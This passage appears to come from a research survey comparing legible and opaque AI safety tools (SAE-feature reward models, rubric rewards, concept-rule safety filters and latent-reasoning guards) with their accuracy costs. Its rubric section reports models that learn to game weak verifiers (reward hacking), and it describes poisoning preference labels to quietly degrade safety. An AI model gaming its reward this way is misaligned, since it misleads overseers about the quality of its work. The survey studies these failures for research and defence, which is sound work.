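Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, did run a like-for-like comparison. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small network on top, with less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the ordinary reward models they compare it with. For each task, they count how often every SAE feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers. They keep the 128 features that most favour the preferred answers and the 128 that most favour the rejected ones. The small network's inputs are the dot products of the activation $z$ with these features' directions:

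$$v = \left(\langle z, d_1\rangle,\; \ldots,\; \langle z, d_{256}\rangle\right).$$

The three tasks are truthfulness (TruthfulQA), general safety (SafeRLHF) and resistance to deliberately provocative prompts (Red-Teaming). The table shows how often each version scores the preferred answer higher. All results use the same layer of Gemma-2-9B.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
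|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| SparseRM's 256 dot products | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

SparseRM loses at most 0.3 points compared with using the whole activation. However, its dot products aren't the same as the features' strengths, which are what the labels describe. Suppose a "negation" feature has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a "joking" feature has $(0.6, 0.8)$. A text that activates only "joking", with a strength of 5, has the activation $(3, 4)$. Its dot product with the "negation" direction is 3, although the text contains no negation. The dot products also include the SAE's reconstruction error, which SARM discards.

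The last row is therefore the better estimate of how much legibility reduces accuracy, because its inputs are the quantities that people label. Using them lowers accuracy by about 2 points on every task, roughly as much as using random directions. Liu and colleagues explain that each answer activates only a few of the selected features, so the feature strengths contain too little information.

Even this may understate how much legibility reduces effectiveness, since the small network mixes its inputs and no feature has a single weight that a person can read. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia. Liu and colleagues found that four of the top ten features for TruthfulQA bear directly on whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks and one for joking and pranks. They don't report testing whether any feature's label predicts its effect on the score.

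### Accuracy on pairs and the model that training produces

Developers want a better language model, and a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is only a proxy for that. SARM's developers reported results only on the proxy, because they didn't use SARM to train a language model. Liu and colleagues did use a reward model to train one, over five rounds. In each round, they had the language model write a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, used the reward model to discard pairs in which the supposedly incorrect answer scored higher, and trained the language model on the remaining pairs.

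| Reward model used as the filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Whole activation | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

The ranking reverses here, with SparseRM ahead by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues think this is because the selected directions remain reliable when the language model's own answers differ from the training data. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The safety tests have 1,000 pairs each, so a 1.2-point lead is 12 pairs, and each score has a standard error of more than a point. The researchers also report the best of the five rounds. The results suggest only that SparseRM trains a model about as well as the unrestricted version.

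### Why the reported losses are so small

Weak baselines probably explain part of these favourable results. The other reward models in the SparseRM study were adapted from a large language model using only about 1,000 labelled examples, and restricting a model can help when data are scarce. SARM's comparison with Skywork doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reports no loss in preference accuracy for a reward model built on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, but that result concerns its method of choosing which concept labels to collect, so it isn't a comparison with an unrestricted reward model.

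There is less support for regularisation, the benefit of keeping a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. It should have made SparseRM more accurate than the version that uses the whole activation, but it didn't. A bigger reason may be that 192 feature strengths or 256 dot products can hold most of the information a reward model needs, whatever the features are called. The loss of accuracy should be clearer when the list of features is short enough to read.

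Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tried this on seven preference datasets. They converted each reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's, and trained an SAE with only 32 features on the differences. About four features were active on each pair. In predicting the preferred reply, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

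Only part of that gap comes from legibility. The features kept 84% of the original embeddings' improvement over guessing, which puts the embeddings at about 0.70. Using a few features instead of the full embeddings therefore loses about 0.03. The remaining 0.06 or so is the difference between fixed embeddings and a model fine-tuned on preferences.

These labels are also much better supported. Movva and colleagues gave each description to a second language model, asked which reply in a pair fitted it better, and kept the description only if the answers correlated significantly with the feature. Three outside researchers rated all 47 features that predicted preferences as interpretable, and 41 as helpful. In one dataset where people had explained their choices in writing, about 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive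 ones. The features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

### Using readable features to correct a reward model

Developers can also use readable features to fix the training data and then train an ordinary, unrestricted reward model on it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on a reward model's activations and gave each feature a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C},$$

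where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the feature's total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and $C$ is the average total across features. If a feature's activity is 300 on preferred answers and 900 on rejected ones, and $C$ is 400, the score is $-600/1600$, or about −0.38. The feature may well represent unsafe content.

GPT-4o then rated the most contrasting features for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating. They also had people rate 100 random features. Over 80% of the human ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly, and none differed by more than 2 on the five-point scale. This comparison tests judgments of whether a feature concerns safety, which is less demanding than testing a specific label.

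Li and colleagues used these features to find preference pairs that were uninformative or misleading about safety. Removing the worst 4% and retraining raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3B model. When they used the reward model's own scores to choose which pairs to remove, the retrained models reached 92.8 and 94.5. Selecting by readable features worked better here, but it had the advantage of targeting safety specifically, and at other removal rates its lead was sometimes negligible.

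Movva and colleagues found a larger effect in a dataset of votes from a public chatbot site. One feature showed that voters strongly disliked refusals, often when the other reply was unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which this feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects.

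Engineers can also use SAE features to correct a reward model while it runs, without retraining it. They can suppress features that react to harmless rewording or a planted trigger, or learn small adjustments to the feature strengths. In all these uses, people can interpret the correction but still not the reward model's score.

### Rewards written in words

Multi-objective reward models predict separate ratings, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combine them into one score. ArmoRM, an example based on Llama 3 8B, scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The two models were trained on different data, so the 5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of legibility. The ratings have familiar names, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can see how the network arrives at each one.

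OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, use narrower statements about a reply, such as whether it contains an apology or judgmental language. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a formula with fitted weights adds the results to an ordinary reward model's score:

$$R = R_{\text{ordinary}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i .$$

OpenAI reported that training with a reward built partly from named features scored 97.1 for balancing safety against needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback. The two approaches also used different data, so the gap may not be due to the rewards alone. The readable part of the reward supplements an unreadable score rather than replacing it.

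Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. In the version described by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a language model called the verifier sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

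For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging immediate care, 3 points for listing three warning signs, and −2 for recommending a drug dose. A reply that urges care, lists two signs and mentions no dose gets $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$, where the 2 is for avoiding the dose. If the verifier miscounts the two signs as three, the reply gets 1.0. Anyone can read the rubric, but the verifier is an ordinary language model, so only part of the reward is legible.

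### Whether a readable reward is easier to game

Training can exploit any imperfect reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) briefly reviews how optimising hard against an ordinary learned reward model eventually worsens the real quality of replies. Rubrics have the same problem, and their structure lets researchers trace its source.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier newly credited the model with meeting and asked three frontier models whether it had met them. With the weak verifier, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

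The model never saw the rubrics during training. It found the verifier's weaknesses by trial and error, so hiding the criteria wouldn't have prevented the gaming. The verifiers made three fairly ordinary kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of 53,447 cases. They accepted part of a compound requirement as the whole, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related but different claim.

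Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger verifier, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Training had made replies more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content and left out much of what makes an answer good. Concept bottlenecks lose accuracy in a similar way when concepts are missing, but here the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

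People who can read a reward can exploit it more directly. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers looked at which features raised a 7B preference model's reward and wrote a reply by hand to exploit them. Li and colleagues also used their safety features for sabotage. Reversing the labels of 5% of the preference pairs cut the 3B model's safety score from 94.9 to 75.1. Its chat score rose slightly, so a check of general quality would have missed the damage.

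But readable rewards also give developers more ways to notice gaming and repair its causes. Movva and colleagues found that people in one dataset disliked expressions of uncertainty, so developers can see that training on it could produce an overconfident model. A written rubric, unlike an ordinary score, can also be put in the trained model's prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, collected the model's replies, and measured how likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. This measure correlated closely with the frontier models' scores (0.91 to 0.97) and showed when training with the weak verifier had stopped helping.

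Researchers are also trying to prevent the gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to detect when a model starts exploiting them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. To find out whether readable rewards are easier to game overall, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on a rubric and another on an ordinary reward model learned from the same judgements, then have independent judges compare the results. Mahmoud's main runs don't settle this because they all use rubrics and differ only in the verifier.

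## Written rules compared with learned safety filters

A safety filter, unlike a reward, acts on a finished system, and it can check both users' requests and the system's replies. Filters can combine written rules with learned parts in several ways, though written rules have a poor reputation here, largely because of keyword lists. In published tests, the more readable filter sometimes performs much better and sometimes slightly worse, but few of these tests change only the readability.

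### Which part of a filter a person can read

A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a listed word. It is completely legible, but it ignores context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) points out that a filter that focuses on alarming words may block a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test.

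Exact rules work much better when software can look up the facts they depend on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payment assistant with a cap on how much it may send to any one recipient in a day. A program can keep a running total and block exactly the payments that would exceed the cap. Ray proves that a program with correct answers to every condition in a rule can block all violations and nothing else, provided that each violation happens at a definite moment and the program can store what the rule depends on. The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" is easy to read but does not meet these requirements, because there is no moment at which blocking an action would enforce it. A ban on emailing private information to unapproved people is also harder to enforce than the cap. The program can check the list of approved people, but deciding whether a text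 contains private information takes judgement, which can be wrong.

For conditions like that, developers can train a detector for each concept and write a logical rule that combines the detectors' outputs. A person can read the rule, but usually not the detectors. Developers can also give a language model the whole policy in words and ask it whether a message breaks the policy. In that case only the written policy is legible, as with a rubric and its verifier.

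Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a written policy only to make training data. The company writes a "constitution" that describes what to allow and what to block, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains classifiers on the examples. The finished classifier is a network that scores text without using the constitution. A later version adds detectors that work on the protected model's internal activations, which makes the filter even harder for a person to read. The constitution describes what its writers wanted the classifier to learn, which may differ from what it learned, just as a steering vector named "honesty" may represent something else.

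### How to count a filter's mistakes

The true positive rate $T$ is the share of harmful messages that a filter flags, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of safe messages that it flags. Neither rate tells an operator how many of the flagged messages are harmful. That share, called precision, also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the proportion of all messages that are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

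In a hypothetical example, a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. The filter flags 90 harmful messages and 999 safe ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are harmful. Catching the ten harmful messages it missed would raise that share to about 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 15%.

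Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The filter in this example has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, but 0.15 on the 100,000 messages above. F1 can compare two filters on one test set, but it is a poor predictor of how either would perform in use. Test results may also not apply to agents because, as Ray notes, blocking one action can change what an agent proposes next.

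Most learned filters produce a score, and operators can catch more harmful messages by lowering the threshold, at the price of more false positives. Ray gives the limit of this trade. Let $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ be the lowest false positive rate possible for a filter that uses information $I$ and misses at most a share $\beta$ of the harmful messages. No rule or combination of rules based on $I$ can do better. If $I$ is a processed version of some richer information $I'$, then

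$$\text{roc}_{I'}(\beta) \le \text{roc}_{I}(\beta).$$

Named concepts are computed from the activations, so the best possible rule over them can't outperform the best possible filter over all the activations. As with other legible methods, rules can still do better in practice when the filter is trained on few examples.

### Rules over concepts inside a model

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) report such a win. They defined 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "build trust" and "taxation", and trained one small network to detect them in a language model's activations as the model writes. They then wrote a logical rule for each of nine kinds of misuse. The rule for tax scams fires if the network detects both "threaten" and "taxation" in the conversation. When a rule fires, the operator can see which words triggered each concept.

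Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier trained directly on activations to detect the nine kinds of misuse, and with filters that use only the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of safe conversations that are allowed through. The figures are averages over the nine categories, with Mistral-7B as the protected model.

| Filter | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
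|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Classifier for whole categories | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.69 | 0.00 |

These figures imply that GAVEL caught about 92% of misuse and the category classifier about 91%. They differed more in false positives, which matter most when harmful requests are rare. The classifier flagged 35% of the safe conversations in the phishing test. Rozenfeld and colleagues think it had learned irrelevant patterns from its broad training examples, a problem that a rule over narrower concepts avoids.

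This comparison is nearly like-for-like, but the two filters learned from different examples and also combine their evidence differently. A tighter test would give a learned classifier the same 23 concept scores, so that the written formulas were the only difference. The test conversations also favour GAVEL, because the researchers chose the categories, wrote rules for them, and had GPT-4.1 generate both the test conversations and the examples of each concept. GAVEL's false positive rate on ordinary conversations was 0.8% in one public dataset and 8.8% in another. At the higher rate, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 1% of GAVEL's flags would be correct.

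A reader can find faults in the written rules before anyone runs a test. For example, GAVEL's rule for election propaganda fires whenever the model is creating content and the topic is electoral politics, so it would presumably also flag a neutral guide to voting. The concept detector can't be checked by reading it, so its labels need testing, as the labels of SAE features do.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a written policy describing what to look for. It did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. When the researchers disguised the misuse, GPT-4's detection rate fell as low as 12% in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. Both filters start from readable instructions, so this result favours monitoring activations over monitoring text but isn't evidence about legibility. The disguises also didn't target GAVEL's own concepts, and the researchers leave that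 kind of attack to future work.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built the rules in *LLMSymGuard*, also known as ConceptGuard, from SAE features instead of chosen concepts. They trained an SAE on the first layer of a 1B Llama model using 1,500 harmful prompts, and kept 134 features that responded to meaningful words. Their rules count how often these features become strongly active. They tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones.

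| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 features active on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least 10 activations in the whole prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The rule that counts ten activations catches far more harmful prompts than Llama Guard, a learned filter, but it flags nearly a quarter of the safe ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, it would flag about 23,600 safe messages to catch 70 harmful ones. The two filters balance misses against false positives differently, so the table can't show which is better. The features do carry some information about harm, because the rule catches more harmful prompts than Llama Guard plus random flagging would. An operator who used Llama Guard and then flagged a random 23.6% of everything it let through would catch only about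 54% of harmful prompts.

These rules are also probably not legible. Aswal and Hudelot found that every one of the 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities. The rules count how many features are active, regardless of what each one means. The rule "block if eight features are active on one word" is easy to read, but nobody can precisely describe the features it counts. Its high false positive rate is therefore weak evidence against rules with meaningful conditions.

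### Reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states

Some filters are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This makes them slow, so two teams have tried moving the reasoning into hidden states that nobody can read. Their experiments come closest to testing how legibility affects a filter's performance.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from GuardReasoner, a filter that writes about 265 tokens of reasoning per decision. They trained it to feed its hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning that state into a word, for an average of between one and four steps. They also trained versions that kept the written reasoning and others that gave only a verdict, using the same starting models and matched settings. The scores are average F1 on three tasks: spotting harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. The times are for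 the original GuardReasoner and RealGuard.

| Model size | Verdict only | Reasoning in words | Reasoning in hidden states | Time, words | Time, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.50 | 82.04 | 82.69 | 425 ms | 27 ms |
| 3B | 82.98 | 82.78 | 84.41 | 622 ms | 49 ms |
| 8B | 82.95 | 83.61 | 85.02 | 792 ms | 57 ms |

Keeping the reasoning in words lowers F1 by 0.65 to 1.63 points and makes each decision 13 to 16 times slower. The slowdown matters more for a filter that has to check every message. Some of the accuracy gap comes from the training schedule, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning one task at a time. When they trained the version with hidden reasoning in a single stage, its lead shrank to 0.14, 1.25 and 0.36 points at the three model sizes. Written reasoning beat the verdict-only version by less than a point at two sizes and did slightly worse at the third.

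Islam and colleagues found an even smaller gap. Their filter, LR-Guard, learned from a teacher model that writes the best case for a prompt being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces these texts with 32 special tokens that it processes in one pass. Across nine combinations of training and test data, it scored higher than its teacher in six. The two were always within 1.5 points of each other, and LR-Guard averaged about 0.2 points higher. It took 0.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 9.8 for the teacher. This comparison is less closely matched than RealGuard's because LR-Guard also learned from the correct labels.

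Both filters can explain a verdict afterwards on request. LR-Guard attempts to reconstruct the teacher's reasoning from its own hidden states. One annotator checked 100 prompts and found that the reconstructed comparison agreed with the filter's verdict in 85 of them. In the other 15, a reader would have received an argument for the opposite verdict.

RealGuard's explanations agree with its verdicts more smoothly, but they may not be informative about the filter. A separate decoder writes them from the conversation and the filter's hidden states. A language model rated 87.73% of the explanations for the 8B filter as acceptable, but the figure was still 83.75% when the decoder received only the conversation. An acceptable explanation is therefore mostly evidence that someone could justify the verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations don't establish what caused a decision,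 and they include a fluent explanation of a wrong decision.

Reasoning written *before* the verdict has a better chance of explaining it, because the filter processes that text when producing the verdict. It can still be a poor guide if the filter would give the same verdict whatever the text said. Researchers could test this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues did a similar test on LR-Guard's hidden states. Replacing them with those from a prompt of the opposite kind generally lowered LR-Guard's confidence in the right verdict, so the hidden states do affect the decision.

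The written argument may not count as a legible component unless it passes a comparable test. If it doesn't count, the loss of about one F1 point would only reflect the effect of producing text, and requiring a reasoning process that people can check could lower F1 by more.

### The same rules as a program and as a prompt

In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) got much better results by making a filter more explicit. Their system, GUARDEN, checks images against regulations on food hygiene, building sites, social media and advertising. A language model breaks each regulation into yes-or-no statements about an image, joined by "and", "or" and "not". For each new image, object detectors, text recognition and a vision model determine whether each statement is true, and a program combines the results into a verdict.

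Kim and colleagues compared this with giving the same vision model, Gemma 4 26B, the rule's original text and asking for a verdict.

| Method | Food | Building sites | Social media | Advertising | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text in a prompt | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| Compiled rules, no detectors | 75.9 | 80.5 | 64.7 | 53.4 | 68.6 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

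GUARDEN leads by 26.8 points. Part of this lead comes from the detectors, but the compiled rules are still 16.7 points ahead in the middle row, where the vision model judges each statement from the image alone. The rules also draw on a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which wrote and checked them in advance. When Kim and colleagues removed the checking, the full system's average fell to about 57, so most of the benefit depends on careful translation.

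The 26.8 points measure the gain from making the steps between the policy and the verdict explicit. They don't compare legible filters with unrestricted ones, because both methods start from a policy that anyone can read. To compare GUARDEN with a learned filter, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision model on labelled images. GUARDEN scored 88.7 on food and 91.1 on building sites, against 81.2 and 89.1 for the fine-tuned model. GUARDEN also has extra tools, so this isn't purely a comparison of rules with training, but it does suggest that rules can match training on a few thousand examples or more. However, GUARDEN is slow, taking roughly 9 to 12 seconds per image.

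Explicit rules seem to help most when a policy has conditions and exceptions that a model tends to blur together. In 2022, for instance, Britain's advertising code changed its test for gambling advertisements. The old rule asked whether an advertisement appealed more to children than to adults. The new one asks whether it appeals strongly to children at all, with an exception for advertisers who take certain precautions. GUARDEN's version of the new rule is

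$$\text{violation} = (\text{character} \lor \text{text} \lor \text{whole advertisement}) \land \lnot\,\text{precautions},$$

where each of the first three terms is true if that element has a strong appeal to children. Kim and colleagues ran both versions on a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot. The old rule allowed it and the new one didn't, which matches the regulator's rulings, and the change needed no retraining.

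Splitting a rule into neutral statements also reduced false alarms. On social media images, the prompted model wrongly reported a violation in 12.1% of cases where the rule didn't apply, compared with 2.0% for GUARDEN. For the rule on dangerous organisations, the rate fell from 52.8% to 7.8%. The rate clearly rose for only one rule, the one on graphic content, from 2.8% to 8.2%.

Kim and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that explicit rules are more robust as regulations get more complicated. Between the simplest and most complicated rules, GUARDEN's lead over prompting grew from 6 to 16 points on building sites and from 25 to 62 on social media, but shrank from 42 to 33 on food and from 30 to 9 on advertising. On another benchmark, whose policy is a fairly flat list of categories, GUARDEN scored about the same as a method that checks simple preconditions (71.1 against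 70.8).

### What a rule leaves out

Rules do badly when the policy is vague or its meaning depends on context. In the advertising domain, 86% of GUARDEN's translation errors were statements with undefined terms such as "large" or "many". Most of the rest were very damaging because the translation had dropped or invented part of the rule. A rule about undisclosed advertising scored 1.3 without the condition for when it applied, and 100 once that condition was restored. A learned filter can fail just as badly on one kind of case, but an engineer can't fix it by finding and restoring a missing line.

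Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, measured how much of a policy can be turned into testable rules. Their software extracts obligations from policy documents, and a language model judges whether each one has an objective pass-or-fail test. The model judged 85.7% of the rules extracted from HIPAA, the American rule on medical privacy, to be testable, compared with 33.3% for eight articles of the EU's AI Act. The software also found a matching rule for only 55% of the passages in the Act where human annotators saw an obligation, compared with 76% for HIPAA.

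The translation can change a policy's meaning as well as its coverage. Datla and colleagues list dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and the loss of the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". An incomplete set of rules can still be useful. When the researchers added three rules from HIPAA to an assistant and tried 60 prompts, many of them deliberately difficult, the share of replies that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%. The test covered only those three rules, so it doesn't show how well the assistant followed the rest of the policy.

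Some judgements never become rules because people make them by comparing a case with earlier ones. Kim and colleagues gave GUARDEN similar past cases to consult. F1 rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points in the four domains, though in three of them the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. A person can read the past cases, but a neural network selects the ones that resemble the new image.

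## Whether the cost of legibility is unavoidable

There is a mathematical argument that requiring legibility must cause some loss of effectiveness, because a requirement that rules out options can't improve the best one. Researchers who work with tables of data, such as medical or credit records, often argue that the loss is avoidable, because so many good models exist that some are bound to be legible. Each argument is valid under its own conditions, and language models probably don't meet all the conditions of the second.

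### The best option in a smaller class

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, don't define interpretability. They treat it as a limit on what a learner may choose. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models available and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the ones that a particular reader counts as interpretable. If $R(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ on new cases, then

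$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h),$$

because every model on the right is also available on the left. The same reasoning covers steering vectors, reward models and filters.

The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but this is true of any subset of models, so it isn't evidence about interpretability in particular. The two can also be equally accurate. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones.

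Engineers also have to use the model that training finds from a limited sample, which is never the best model in its class. That model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and restricting the class can raise it but not lower it. The estimation error is the extra error from fitting chance patterns in the sample, and it is usually lower for a smaller class.

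A linear regression shows how using only legible inputs can reduce one source of error while adding another. Suppose the noise in the outcome has variance 1. Fitting $k$ coefficients to $n$ examples by least squares adds $k/n$, on average, to the squared error at those inputs. An unrestricted model uses 50 inputs that together capture everything predictable, so it adds $50/n$. A legible model uses only the five inputs that have names, so it adds $5/n$, plus 0.10 from leaving out the rest.

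| Training examples | Legible model's added error | Unrestricted model's added error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 450 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.101 | 0.01 |

With 100 examples, the legible model does much better than the unrestricted model learned from them, although a better unrestricted model exists. With 5,000 examples, the legible model's added error is ten times as large as the unrestricted model's.

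The legible model leads early because it has few coefficients, not because they have names. An engineer with no legibility requirement could get much of this benefit by shrinking the 50 coefficients towards zero. A fair comparison on scarce data should therefore include an unrestricted method designed for it.

The advantage of a smaller class also tends to shrink when outcomes are predictable. Standard limits on estimation error are roughly $\sqrt{C/n}$ for a class with capacity $C$ and $n$ examples, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that these limits can fall to about $C/n$ if the class contains a nearly perfect model. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, an unrestricted class with a capacity of 50 and a nearly perfect model has a limit of 0.005. A legible class with a capacity of 5 but no such model has a higher limit, 0.022, despite being smaller.

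*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must give a different output from the model on at least one input, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that does the job. If a short program matched the model on every input, it would itself be a short program for the model, so the model would already be simple. This rules out a perfect short explanation of a complicated model, but it doesn't show that legibility must reduce performance, since a short model may differ from the complicated one only where the complicated one is wrong.

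### The price depends on the definition

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat the cost as a curve. They build models in steps that a reader can follow one at a time, such as adding a coefficient to a formula or a split to a decision tree. If $c(m)$ is a model's error and $\mathcal{L}(m)$ measures how hard it is to read, the best model at reading level $\ell$ solves

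$$\min_m\; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell .$$

The price at that level is the gap between this error and the lowest error at any level.

Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to have the same spread. The best formula is

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight},$$

with a mean squared error of 0.25. The correlation between height and weight is 0.9, from which one can work out that the best formula with a single coefficient is $1.27 \times \text{height}$, with an error of about 0.42. So the price is 0.17 for a reader who can handle one coefficient, and zero for a reader who can handle two.

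But the longer formula lowers its age estimate as weight increases, even though heavier children tend to be older. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also consider how much sense each step makes. Starting with the height term gives a partial formula with an error of 1.13. Starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using neither. Requiring every step to be reasonably accurate could therefore increase the accuracy lost to legibility, even with the same data and available formulas.

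*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports the trade-off between performance and interpretability for models that predict high-ozone days from 72 measurements. A model using one measurement had an AUC of 0.802. The best model on the trade-off curve used five measurements, with no interactions between them, and reached 0.878, close to an unrestricted boosted-tree model. On that dataset, someone who can understand five separate effects can therefore have a legible model with almost no loss in performance.

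### The argument from many good models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model doesn't have to lose accuracy to be interpretable. Uncertainty in the data often leaves many models about equally accurate. If these models are varied enough, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them closely. An accurate interpretable model therefore often exists, though it may be hard to find.

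Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\mathcal{F}_2$ be a class of complex models and $\hat{L}(f)$ the loss of model $f$ on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F}_2 : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}_{\min} + \theta\}.$$

The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways.

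Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be a simpler class inside $\mathcal{F}_2$. The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Closeness.** Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $\delta$, where distance measures how far apart two models' outputs are.
- **Smoothness.** Models with similar outputs have similar losses. If two models are $\delta$ apart, their losses differ by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$.

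The proof packs non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ into the Rashomon set, each centred on a good model. By closeness, each ball contains a simple model. These simple models are all different because the balls don't overlap, and they are all good because the balls lie inside the Rashomon set. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, so it contains more simple models.

If closeness fails, the simple models can all be clustered in one part of $\mathcal{F}_2$, far from the good ones. If smoothness fails, a simple model very close to a good one can still be bad.

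Closeness gives every good model, including the best one, a simple neighbour whose loss is at most $K\delta$ higher. Requiring a simple model therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by at most $K\delta$, even if there are very few good models. Having many good models matters more when closeness isn't guaranteed, since a simple model then has more chances of being near one.

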